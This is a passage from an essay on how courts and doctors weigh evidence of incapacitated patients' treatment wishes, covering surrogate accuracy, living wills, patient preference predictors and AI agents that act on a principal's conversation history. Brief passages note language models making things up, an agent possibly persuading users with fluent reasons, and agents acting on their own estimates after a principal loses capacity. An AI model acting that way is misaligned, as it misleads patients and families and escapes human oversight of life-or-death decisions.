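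Confidence is a weak guide to accuracy. More than 80 per cent of the Swiss respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who answered "very well" about medical treatment got about half a question more right, out of three, than those who said they knew little, so a judge can give a confident relative's account some extra weight. Yale Daily News' *Surrogates overly confident of patients treatment preferences* (2018) reported a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. Of the surrogates studied, 75 per cent were extremely confident, but only 21 per cent knew how the patient rated every health state the researchers asked about. This test was strict, because a surrogate who misjudged a single state failed it but might still have made the right decision in most situations.

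Relatives tend to err towards their own preferences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants expected their partners to choose much as they would. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, found that when a patient's wishes were unclear, people were more likely to choose the treatment they would want themselves. They concluded that it is important to pick a surrogate with similar preferences. This is sensible advice, because such a surrogate can choose as the patient would even without knowing the patient's wishes.

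In *Jobes*, the New Jersey court trusted close relatives partly because of what they know about the patient. Suppose that half of all patients in some condition would refuse a feeding tube, and that a husband is right 68 per cent of the time whichever answer his wife would give. If he says she would refuse, there is a 68 per cent chance that he is right. That meets the ordinary civil standard, but if a mistaken death is three times as bad as mistaken treatment, the probability must be at least 75 per cent. If three quarters of patients would refuse, his word raises the probability from 75 to about 86 per cent, but most of that comes from knowing what other patients want.

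These figures are averages, and the overall one does not distinguish between a husband who can describe what his wife said when her mother was dying and one who simply feels sure of her wishes.

### Giving relatives the living will

If relatives guess badly because patients have never told them enough, a living will ought to help. Ditto (2001) tested this in *Advance directives as acts of communication* with 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and their chosen surrogates, 62 per cent of whom were spouses and 29 per cent children. The surrogates predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios.

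Ditto randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. Surrogates in the control group made their predictions without any document. The other four groups used a directive that the patient had filled in:

- a directive about particular medical scenarios, which the surrogate read without discussing it
- the same kind of directive, which the surrogate read and discussed with the patient
- a directive about the patient's values, read without discussion
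- a directive about values, read and discussed

None of the four did significantly better than the control group in any illness scenario or for any treatment. But if the patient had not completed a directive before the study, discussion made pairs more comfortable and made them feel that the surrogate understood the patient better.

With about 80 pairs in each group, the trial could have missed a small improvement. But the surrogates had unusually good conditions. They had just read the patient's document, in half of the intervention groups they had also discussed it with the patient, and nobody was dying. A family that finds a form eight years later has none of these advantages.

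Ditto tested whether a document helps someone predict a patient's answers, so the result has less bearing on documents a doctor can follow without guessing. Georgette Malette's card was one of these, because it refused blood in all circumstances. The trial is more relevant to forms like the living will of AB, the brain-damaged Englishman, whose refusal depended on how far he would recover. It also gives some support to Simons, who doubted that a living will would have changed the outcome of Mary O'Connor's case.

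People respond to a written wish when it clearly applies to the decision they face. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* describes an experiment by Nicholas and colleagues, who asked participants whether a spouse should choose life-extending care for an imaginary incapacitated patient of 85. When the patient had no dementia, 23 per cent chose life extension if the patient preferred comfort care, and 92 per cent did if the patient preferred life-extending care. For a patient with dementia, the figures were 11 and 68 per cent.

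A clear preference therefore changed most people's decisions. But about a third of respondents would not have given life-extending care to a patient with dementia even though they knew she wanted it, perhaps because they thought such a life was not worth prolonging. Better evidence would not have changed these respondents' minds, whereas courts worry mostly about surrogates who misread the evidence. Schreiber's rule protects patients from such surrogates by requiring treatment to continue if the patient asked for it in spite of any pain.

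A document can also misstate the patient's wishes on the day she signs it. For *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff who run planning consultations in Taiwan. A social worker remembered a patient who said nothing during the session and then chose to receive every treatment. The shocked family kept asking questions, and it emerged that the patient wanted to die with dignity. The patient soon signed a new form. The questions may have uncovered what the patient had wanted all along, or the patient may have given in to relatives. A judge who saw only the later form would not know to ask which had happened.

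Hsu and colleagues built a website with AI assistants that ask such questions and explain treatments. In a comparison with 12 users, the assistants improved people's knowledge and confidence in their decisions. The researchers did not test whether the resulting documents predict people's choices better, and Ditto's trial is a good reason not to assume they do.

Hospital records are an even less certain guide. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review, cites a study at several hospitals that compared the care patients said they wanted with the orders in their medical records. The two agreed only 30.2 per cent of the time. An order may show what a doctor decided, or that the doctor never asked what the patient wanted.

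### Whether the answers last

A court that relies on an old statement assumes that the patient still meant it when she lost capacity. Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences*, found 59 articles that followed people's preferences over time. Of these, 24 gave enough data to calculate the share of preferences that stayed the same, and in 17 of the 24 that share was above 70 per cent. Seriously ill outpatients and people in hospital generally changed their preferences less than healthier older adults did, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it.

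In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 studies published since 2014, covering 5,711 seriously ill patients. In ten of those studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

The two reviews conflict less than they appear to. Auriemma and colleagues counted stable preferences or people, often over two interviews, while Murali and colleagues counted any patient who changed at least once, and some of their studies questioned patients up to seven times. Suppose each patient has a 15 per cent chance of changing their answer from one interview to the next. Then 15 per cent of patients will have changed after two interviews, and about 62 per cent will have changed at least once after seven, though they are no more fickle. Murali and colleagues did find that studies with more interviews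 recorded more change. They also included preferences about where to die, which the earlier review left out.

Their results complicate the legal idea that a statement loses force as it ages. Among the 15 better studies, instability was not statistically significantly associated with the time between interviews or the length of follow-up. Steady drift in preferences should produce more change over longer gaps. But if preferences fluctuate with a patient's health, mood and understanding of her prognosis, asking more often will reveal more change even over a short period. Murali and colleagues cite research in which terminally ill patients rated their will to live every 12 hours, and the ratings rose and fell with their condition.

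This is suggestive, but 15 studies are too few to rule out an effect of time, and the estimate for longer gaps pointed towards more change. None of the 25 studies followed patients for more than six years, so they provide no direct evidence about a blood refusal signed twenty years ago. They do suggest that a judge should ask about both the date of the patient's statement and her circumstances at the time. A remark made last month in despair after a bad diagnosis may be a worse guide than a calm one from five years earlier.

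Bereavement may also change people's preferences. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 85 people in Granada aged 65 or older answered questions about six illnesses twice, 18 months apart. The researchers reported that 86 per cent did not change their preferences. Being in hospital made no difference, but the death of a relative did. This gives some support to Wachtler's suspicion that Mary O'Connor's remarks were immediate reactions to deaths she had witnessed, but it doesn't settle whether a bereaved person's new view is temporary or better informed.

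Some wishes are also more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked how important various aims were to them. At least 80 per cent gave stable answers about comfort, independence, quality of life, supporting those close to them and staying out of hospital. Only 61 per cent gave stable answers about the importance of extending life, which is the question courts usually have to decide. Someone who wants to leave useful evidence may do better to explain what she values about her life than to record only whether she wants it prolonged. However, the directives about values in Ditto's trial did not help relatives predict patients' treatment choices either.

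These studies also show that the relatives' 68 per cent accuracy partly reflects patients' own inconsistency. If patients themselves give a different answer in 15 or 20 per cent of cases, even a husband who knew his wife perfectly would sometimes fail to match what she told the researchers that day.

### Changes people don't notice

Elizabeth Loftus, the memory specialist who gave evidence in *Jobes*, later worked with Ditto on a study of how well people remember their own treatment choices, which Stefanie Sharman and colleagues published in 2008. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills*, the researchers asked 401 people over 65 which life-sustaining treatments they would want if they were seriously ill, then asked them a year later to recall their answers. About a third had changed their minds, and most of those people did not think they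 had.

Mood may contribute to changes in treatment decisions. Sharman (2011), in *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions*, put participants in a good or bad mood and asked them about treatments such as tube feeding in a coma. Four weeks later, they answered the same questions after being put in the same or the opposite mood. A bad mood at the second session made participants more likely to change their decisions and was associated with false memories of their earlier ones.

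These findings undermine one of Wachtler's reasons for preferring written statements, that people who put a wish in writing will announce a change of mind. A woman who doesn't realise she has changed her mind won't announce it, and may go on carrying her card on the assumption that it still reflects her views. Munby's approach has a similar gap, because he expected anyone who said a refusal had lapsed to point to some sign of it, and an unnoticed change may leave none.

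False memory is also a reason to prefer a record made at the time. If people can misremember their own choices after a year, a friend's account of a choice someone else made eight years ago deserves at least as much caution. Nancy Cruzan's later witnesses gave accounts of this kind. A patient can also reread a written record and change it if she disagrees.

### Patients who want relatives to decide

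Low accuracy matters less if patients care more about who decides than about which treatment they get. *Surrogate Wars*, an article that defends families against doctors who want to overrule them, argues that the public wants relatives to make end-of-life decisions. It cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 in 10 adults favoured their closest family member. It also claims that surrogates predict preferences with high accuracy, which overstates a figure of 68 per cent, though it is right that they do better than doctors.

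A 2026 review, *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, reports that over half of the patients studied preferred to have a surrogate decide for them if they lost capacity. This preference was especially common in Asia, and most older Korean and Japanese adults would rather leave medical decisions to their families than decide alone. Younger patients wanted more control. In one study of young adults with heart failure, 59 per cent wanted to be the main decision-maker.

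If a patient wants her daughter to decide, the daughter can still make a good decision after wrongly predicting what her mother would choose. The patient may expect her daughter to consider things the patient could not foresee, such as a new treatment or the strain on the family, but the accuracy studies would count any departure from the patient's hypothetical answer as an error. Murali and colleagues similarly want planning to prepare patients and families to make decisions when they arise, instead of relying on choices made in advance.

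But wanting a relative to decide is different from letting him override a known wish. A woman may choose her husband because she expects him to do what she asked. The Pew figure does not distinguish between these attitudes, so a judge can't use it to excuse a husband who ignores her refusal. It supports him best when she left no clear instructions and would have trusted him to do what he thought right.

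The figure is even less help when relatives disagree, as Terri Schiavo's husband and parents did, because a general wish for the family to decide does not identify which relative should. Patients could settle both points in writing. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested using advance directives to ask people how they want decisions made if they lose capacity. Patients could also state on the form whether the person they name may depart from their instructions, which they can decide without imagining any illness.

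## Patient preference predictors: whether a forecast is evidence of a wish

A crude rule based on opinion polls matched patients' answers about as often as their relatives did, which suggested that a computer program with better data might be more accurate than the relatives. Bioethicists call such a program a patient preference predictor and intend it for patients who left no usable instructions.

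### Two designs

Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the first design for a patient preference predictor in 2014. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes how it would work. Researchers ask a large random sample of the public which treatments they would want in various medical situations, and record each person's age, sex, insurance status and similar facts. They then identify which facts are associated with which choices. When a patient loses capacity, her doctor enters the same facts about her, whether or not she took part in the survey, and the program estimates how likely she is to want the treatment.

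The 2024 article proposes a second design, the personalized patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers start with a large language model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next word, and fine-tune it by training it further on text by or about one person. This could include her medical records, questionnaire answers, emails, blog posts, and shopping and browsing history. They can give the medical records more weight by training the model on them more often. Ideally she gives permission while she has capacity; otherwise her surrogate does. The family or doctor can then ask the model about a treatment. It should estimate what she would choose, how strongly she would feel about it, and how involved she would want her family to be.

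Earp and colleagues imagine S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about her wishes, as Terri Schiavo's did. Rid and Wendler's predictor might estimate that most young women of her background would refuse further tube feeding, while a P4 might infer from S's own writing that she would probably want it.

### What exists so far

*Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that no clinic had adopted a predictor by October 2025. Ferrario and colleagues attribute this to researchers conceiving the predictor as an elaborate copy of a living will, which gives the same few general preferences regardless of the ward, the time available or the people involved. Earp and colleagues, now writing with Rid and Wendler, had still not finished a prototype of the P4 in early 2026.

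Two critics of the idea, Starke and Jox, joined other researchers to build the first working predictor that used machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to train models to predict whether a person would want CPR if her heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. The best average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did.

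This is a modest gain. In the Swiss survey of couples described earlier, 63 per cent wanted resuscitation. If Starke's participants answered similarly, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 63 per cent of the time, and the best model would make about a fifth fewer mistakes. CPR is also among the treatments people know best, so the result is weak evidence that a model could predict wishes about a feeding tube for someone like Robert Wendland.

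Survey answers may rest on a misunderstanding. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that older Swiss adults who overestimate how many people survive CPR are more likely to want it. A model that predicts such answers perfectly will reproduce the mistake. *Conroy*'s subjective test requires an informed decision, and survey respondents who have the facts wrong haven't made one.

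A language-model version is under development in Singapore. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns a person's priorities by taking her through scenarios, and reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype. But someone who can work through scenarios can also say what she wants. The figure doesn't show how accurately the software would predict the wishes of a patient who was already unconscious if it had only her emails.

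### Simulations of particular people

Outside medicine, Joon Sung Park and others tested language models that simulate real people. In a 2024 study, they interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and gave a model the interviews. The simulations' answers to a long social survey matched the participants' answers about 85 per cent as often as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues, who rely on this study, suggest that 85 per cent accuracy about medical wishes would be much better than most relatives manage.

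Relatives' 68 per cent is the share of their predictions that were correct, while Park's 85 per cent is his simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of figure for simulations of more than 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions. The simulations were right 71.7 per cent of the time, which was 87.7 per cent of the participants' own consistency. So the participants repeated their own answers about 82 per cent of the time. If Park's participants were equally consistent, his simulations were right about 70 per cent of the time, close to the figure for relatives. The comparison is rough, because answers about politics or shopping may be easier or harder to predict than answers about feeding tubes.

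Toubia and colleagues tried over a dozen ways of describing a person to the model, and accuracy hardly changed. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that such tests show how well a simulation predicts answers researchers already have, but don't establish how often researchers can skip asking people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions don't make simulations faithful to individuals.

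In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models were given 20 of a person's decisions about who should get a kidney and then predicted that person's other decisions. The examples barely improved the predictions. But a small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions predicted about 82 per cent of the person's other choices when they had to pick, and 76 per cent when they could be undecided. The examples therefore held enough information to make better predictions, but the language models failed to use it. Newer models or proper fine-tuning might do better. An ordinary statistical model, fitted to choices a patient made to train it, might also serve the patient better than a simulation of their personality.

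Some studies of medical choices use synthetic patients, so they test less than they seem to. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* asked GPT-4 to predict the cancer treatment decisions of 50 synthetic patients, whom the researchers had generated from real patients' answers. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* asked it to predict how 605 synthetic patients would respond to kidney transplant offers. A statistical formula produced those 605 patients' choices, so even a perfect score would show only that GPT-4 can recover the formula's pattern, and real patients' choices may be less regular.

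People also have trouble telling when a simulation is going wrong. For *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers asked 68 academics, managers and students to guess the results of five experiments, first with human participants and then with simulations of them. The guesses about people were consistently more accurate. For three of the five experiments, the guesses about the simulations were off by more than chance could easily explain. Someone who knows people well may therefore be poor at judging whether a simulated patient sounds right.

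### Eighty per cent of people like her

Suppose a predictor had none of these faults. A woman is in a persistent vegetative state, and a careful survey shows that 80 per cent of people like her would refuse tube feeding in that condition. Nobody knows anything about her own view, because she left no form or remark and no relative can describe her.

As a forecast, 80 per cent is reasonable. It passes the ordinary civil standard, and also the 75 per cent threshold that applies if W, the harm of wrongly stopping treatment, is three times K, the harm of wrongly continuing it. A hundred such women would fare as follows:

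| Policy | Wrongly treated | Wrongly allowed to die | Total harm if W = 3K | Total harm if W = 9K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue for everyone | 80 | 0 | 80K | 80K |
| Stop for everyone | 0 | 20 | 60K | 180K |

Under *Conroy*'s subjective test, life-sustaining treatment may be withheld or withdrawn when it is clear that the particular patient would have refused it. Justice Schreiber called the average person's choice irrelevant. On that reading, a survey proves nothing about what the patient would have chosen, even if 95 per cent of respondents would refuse treatment.

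Legal theorists know this difficulty from other cases. Suppose a bus hits a pedestrian at night and nobody sees which company owns it, but one company runs 80 per cent of the buses on that road. Her claim against that company is more likely true than not. Most people still feel that she should not win on market share alone, but they might let her win if a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time said he had read the company's name on the bus. The probability is the same in both cases, so the objection must concern something else. In 2018 the philosopher Sharadin applied this problem, which he called naked statistical evidence, to preference predictors. Earp and colleagues count him among the critics who want a prediction to rest on the patient's own values.

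One plausible answer is that good evidence depends on the fact it is supposed to prove. If another company's bus had hit the pedestrian, the witness would probably have read another name, but the market share would be the same. Likewise, the survey figure would be 80 per cent whether the woman belonged to the majority or to the 20 per cent who want to live. But if she had wanted doctors to keep her alive, she probably wouldn't have told her sister, "Never do that to me." Every kind of proof on Schreiber's list depends on the patient's wishes in this way, because it starts with something the patient said, did or believed.

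But using the remark as evidence also depends on a generalisation about other people, as it did with Mary O'Connor's remarks, and the answer doesn't help a doctor when there is no remark. Continuing treatment is not based on the woman's own view either, and it is probably not what she would have chosen.

If a hospital could treat the 80 per cent figure as proof of a patient's wishes, it could stop treatment as soon as it knew the patient's age and diagnosis, and nobody would have a reason to look for old friends who might remember the patient's views. The second hearing in Nancy Cruzan's case depended on such a search. People in the minority who wanted treatment would also lose it unless they had left evidence of that wish.

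The survey is weak evidence of what any one patient would have said if asked. It doesn't show that the patient had a wish, since she may never have thought about feeding tubes. Its best use in court is to help interpret other evidence, as the Colorado poll did in the calculation about Nancy Cruzan's remarks. The conclusion then rests partly on something the patient herself said, though Schreiber would not have admitted the survey under the subjective test.

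### People unlike the average

The designers of a predictor must choose who counts as "people like her". Perhaps 80 per cent of women her age would refuse, but only 50 per cent of women her age who go to church every week. The prediction depends on which facts the designers include, and no fact about the patient determines which group is the right one.

A good overall score can also hide bad results for a minority. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients belong to a large group and 100 to a small one, and that 750 patients in the large group and 50 in the small group would refuse treatment. A program that predicts refusal for everybody is right 800 times, or 80 per cent, but it is wrong about half of the small group. Each of those mistakes could end the life of someone who wanted to live. Rid and Wendler's design can reduce this problem by recording which group a patient belongs to, but then it treats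 her differently because of her background. Insurance status is especially awkward because poorly insured people may refuse treatment for fear of the bills, and a program that learns this pattern would predict refusal for other poor patients even if someone else is paying.

Personalized predictors have a related weakness. Marchegiani's *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) cites research showing that the data behind leading language models is biased and culturally unrepresentative. If a patient has written little, the model relies on what it learned from everyone else. Earp and colleagues think predictors could do the most good for patients who have nobody to speak for them, and want extra safeguards for them. But someone as private as Claire Conroy would leave a P4 very little to work with, so its prediction would probably reflect other people's preferences instead of hers.

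### Objections and replies

Starke and Jox argued, before they built their own predictor, that respect for a patient's autonomy requires understanding her reasons, which a language model can't do. Earp and colleagues (2026) doubt that understanding is necessary. If a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, knowing that helps his family even if they don't know why. Relatives' poor predictions suggest that they don't often grasp a patient's reasons either.

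That is a fair reply if the goal is only to match his choice. But reasons are also useful to a court, because it can test them. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could provide some, and in their example it cites an email from June 1990 in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive in the state his friend's father was in after a stroke. Language models sometimes make things up, so somebody would have to find the original email. If found, it would be better evidence than the prediction.

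Scholars also disagree about what a predictor should predict. Schwan, another commentator, distinguished the choice a patient would actually make from the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second, and give the example of a patient whose morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse intravenous drugs. Predicting the choice that best fits her values creates two problems. First, someone has to decide which of her fears don't count, whereas substituted judgment is supposed to respect even odd preferences. Second, researchers can no longer check the program simply by comparing its output with her answers.

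Nobody can check a prediction at the moment it matters, but Earp and colleagues point out that this is just as true of relatives' predictions. They would compare all the methods on people who still have capacity and choose whichever does best, which might be a predictor. Their argument is less reassuring about the wording of questions. Sharadin noted in 2024 that politeness or word choice can change a language model's output even if the content stays the same. Earp and colleagues answer that people are susceptible to framing too, and that designers could restrict users to well-tested questions. A husband's answer may also change with the wording, but a lawyer can cross-examine him about it.

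Critics also object to the records a P4 would learn from, because people post a flattering version of their lives on social media and may hide unpopular views. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can use interviews and medical records instead, that some people express themselves more honestly online than in person, and that patients also try to make a good impression in planning conversations with doctors. They would let each person decide in advance which records the model may use. Another worry is that a fine-tuned model will still repeat the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on technical choices and that researchers should build a P4 and test it. This is a reasonable research plan, but until someone carries it out, a family can't know whether the output reflects the patient's views or those most common in the training data.

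A predictor may also put pressure on relatives. A daughter who believes her mother would want treatment may find it hard to maintain that view when the predictor gives a 78 per cent chance of refusal. Rahimzadeh, one of the critics, thought the daughter might feel that the burden of proof had shifted to her. Earp and colleagues say that families should be free to ignore the predictor unless the patient wanted it used, that doctors already expect relatives to justify their views, and that people must remain responsible for the decision. They add that disagreeing with the prediction might prompt the daughter to ask whether she is following her mother's wishes or her own. When an anonymous reviewer objected that even an optional predictor could put pressure on families, they conceded the risk and proposed starting with small, closely observed trials.

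Settling a dispute like the one over S would be the most demanding use of a predictor. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argued that a predictor should clearly outperform relatives before anyone uses it to challenge them or to settle their quarrels. Earp and colleagues grant that the case for a P4 is strongest if it is much more accurate than relatives, but they still see advantages in one that is only as accurate, such as speed and relief for people who dread deciding alone. Those are good reasons to offer it to a willing family, but they give a judge no reason to prefer it to a wife's testimony. Their co-author Walter Sinnott-Armstrong owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, as they disclose in the article.

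### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani argues that a P4 fails no matter what messages the patient left. If her messages show what she wanted, her family should read them. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing and presents the result as hers. Nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's output to a particular message, so the family can't tell whether a prediction reflects her messages or other people's writing. The problem would be worse if the software imitated her voice.

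Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. For most of her life, Alice said in messages and posts that withdrawing life support was a sin, as her church taught. Recently she had told a close friend that she had doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a P4 to predict, from the view that appears most often, that Alice wants life support. A person who read the messages in order would notice the doubts and might guess why she hid them.

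Instead of a P4, Marchegiani proposes software that searches a patient's records and shows the family what she wrote, word for word, with the date, the source and a link. It would list statements for and against treatment, which the family and doctors would then weigh. Judges have long wanted this kind of information because they can ask how old each message is, who received it and whether she was joking. But a search for her views on life support might also reveal private matters, such as an affair, so Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

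The argument against the P4 is persuasive at its two extremes, but much evidence lies between them. A patient who never mentioned life support may still have left many small signs of the kind relatives notice, and a good statistical model might combine them better than a tired family could. Marchegiani would probably object that the model relies on how other people with those traits choose, but her own proposal also does this to some extent. Her sample results list Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse life support, and an email saying that her faith mattered to her as a sign that she might want it. Neither the registration nor the email mentions treatment, so the software sorted them by what such facts usually suggest, although with her proposal the family can see the inference and reject it.

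### Better directives, or a different use

Funer and Hempeler argue in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice* (2026) that a deliberate statement of will respects a patient's autonomy more than even a highly accurate prediction does. They accept that predictors may help where no guidance exists, but want more investment in digital tools that help people plan and write directives. The bus puzzle supports their view, because a forecast, unlike a directive, may not depend on what the patient decided.

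Earp and colleagues answer that doctors have promoted advance directives for decades with little success. They cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Better software might not change that. But they also mention Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a P4 could draft a directive while the person still has capacity, and she could correct and approve it. This would partly reconcile the two sides, because a prediction she has read and accepted is her own statement. That statement would be weak evidence if she merely clicked "approve", just as the Welsh patient may have signed a form to make the nurse leave. The record should therefore show what she changed and why.

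A person could give written permission for doctors to use a predictor if she loses capacity. This resembles appointing an agent, which Justice O'Connor recommended in *Cruzan*. A court would need to believe only that she chose this way of deciding and knew how often the predictor is wrong, not that the forecast was her wish.

For patients who did neither, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictions to judge best interests. They grant, for the sake of argument, that impersonal data can never show what a particular patient wanted. But doctors in intensive care often have to decide by best interests anyway, and predictions might make those decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. Weissglass and colleagues call this use a "safe harbour" in which researchers could develop predictors and learn how well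 they work. Preferences matter to both substituted judgement and best interests, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes, so the proposal doesn't just relabel the predictions.

A preference predictor suits a woman about whom nobody knows anything. A doctor can use a survey to support the statement that "most people in her position would find this treatment a burden" without claiming to report her decision. That statement would not be enough under *Conroy*'s objective tests, which also require her to be in pain. New York's 2010 Act leaves more room for it, because a surrogate must ask whether treatment is an extraordinary burden, and other people's views might help to answer that.

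Treating a survey as evidence of a patient's interests rather than her wishes gives less protection to a patient in the minority. If she would have wanted to live but her doctor follows a survey in which most people would refuse treatment, she dies either way. Handler's proposal in *Conroy* had the same weakness. A hospital that uses predictions in this way should therefore first search for evidence of the patient's own views, and let even a modest sign that she wanted treatment outweigh the survey.

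## An AI agent that cites its principal's conversation history

A preference predictor gives its estimate to a relative or a doctor, who decides what to do, but an AI agent can act on its own estimate. Software that already pays a woman's bills and answers her mail could continue after she has a stroke, and could justify each step by quoting what she had typed to it over the years. She is its principal, the person it acts for, and the stored exchanges are her conversation history. The judges in the earlier cases had no such record. Mary O'Connor's daughters had to remember seventeen years of remarks that a log would have preserved word for word, with their dates.

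### Fifteen people train a stand-in

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) tested a stand-in of this kind with 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68. In four workshops, the participants trained a prototype called ACPAgent to speak for them about future medical care. Six of them could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them.

Each participant first chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered most, and rated how they would trade a longer life against pain and cost. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing at the bedside. In each scenario, they said whether they would want CPR and why before seeing the agent's recommendation and its reasons. They then said whether they agreed and what the agent had overlooked. The researchers "trained" the agent by putting the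 participant's latest answers into the next prompt for GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. They did not include answers from earlier rounds.

Participants agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations, or 86.7 per cent, after reading its reasons. NUS Medicine reported the same figure for its early prototype, presumably from this study. The choices participants had made beforehand matched only 56 of the recommendations, or 75 per cent. The other nine agreements were with recommendations opposite to what the participant had just chosen.

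ACPAgent's 56 matches out of 75 may reflect little personal knowledge. A program that gave the majority's answer in each scenario, without any information about the individual, would have matched 53 choices, three fewer than ACPAgent. The majority program's score is slightly inflated because its answers come from the same people it is tested on.

The nine reversals are hard to interpret. The agent may have reminded people of something they cared about and had overlooked, or it may have persuaded them with fluent reasons. One woman said the software gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling", which is consistent with either explanation.

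Participants wanted several kinds of control over such an agent. One man said his trust would depend on who owned and ran it. Others wanted secure storage, or wanted a doctor or relative to take final responsibility. One woman trusted the agent because she had trained it, but also wanted somebody to see that she had done so. Another participant would have given it more power, because she preferred its decision to that of a doctor or relatives "that want you to live no matter what".

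Approval from people who can still object is weak evidence that an agent is accurate. They risk little by trusting it, since they can reject its next recommendation. Participants in the workshops rejected ten recommendations. If they had lost capacity, a doctor following the agent would have carried out those ten, as well as the nine that contradicted the participant's first choice, without anyone being able to tell.

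The woman who wanted a witness also said her confidence would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested the agent. A record of such tests would be useful evidence if she gave her answer before she saw the agent's. It would still cover only the situations she had tried, and every scenario in the workshops was about CPR.

### What the records are worth

The table lists the kinds of record an agent may hold about its principal, roughly from strongest to weakest evidence, although a careless instruction can be weaker evidence than a careful remark.

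| Record | Is it authentic and complete? | Did she have capacity? | Did the agent prompt it? | Did she act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | Check that she wrote it and did not just leave a default setting in place | Ask how she was when she last confirmed it | Less likely if the wording is her own | Did she let the agent follow it for years? |
| Past choice | A bank or buyer may have a separate copy | Ask about the day she chose | Did the agent recommend it? | The choice is itself an act; look for others like it |
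| Remark in conversation | The words survive, but tone and deleted exchanges do not | Illness, drink or exhaustion may matter | Read the agent's previous question | What did she do the next day? |
| Agent's summary | The wording is not hers, and its sources may be gone | Depends on the conversations behind it | The agent wrote all of it | Did she read and correct it? |
| Agent's inference | Nobody can repeat it unless the model and its inputs survive | She may never have formed a view | The agent produced all of it | Usually she never saw it |

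A standing instruction is strong evidence because the principal meant the agent to obey it, but it may not cover what happens later. Suppose a principal told her agent never to sell anything worth more than $1,000 without asking her. If she then has a stroke and can't answer, the instruction shows that she wanted to make large decisions herself, but not what she would have decided.

Past choices are usually better evidence than statements, because people give something up when they refuse an offer or pay for something. But people can make the same choice for very different reasons. One of Sim's participants, a widow, wanted CPR in most of the scenarios, although she thought it seldom worked, because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried. Software that learned only from her answers might conclude that she wanted to live as long as possible, and badly misjudge whether she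 would want a feeding tube.

A genuine log can mislead because it is incomplete. People delete conversations, companies erase old ones, and a mother may tell her daughter things she never types into a phone. A grandson or carer may also have used her account. Duane Horton's farewell note was persuasive partly because his handwritten journal referred to it, and a conversation history may need a similar link to evidence outside the software.

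A person's capacity can be hard to judge from a conversation log. If the assistant works out what a garbled request means and answers it smoothly, the log may make someone whose mind is failing look competent.

A summary can turn an inference into a supposed statement. In the Cruzan case, Missouri's highest court reported something close to the trial judge's own inference as if Nancy Cruzan had said it. The same can happen when an agent stores a summary and later works from it, so anyone who relies on the summary should check the original conversation. An inference about something the principal never discussed is a forecast and has the same weaknesses as the personalized predictors.

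### Getting the log into court

A lawyer who wants a judge to read the log must first authenticate it by showing that it is what she claims. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" of this (United States Code, *Article IX. Authentication and Identification*, 2011). *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) explains that the same rule covers emails, texts and Facebook posts. A daughter who had often watched her mother use the assistant could probably provide enough evidence.

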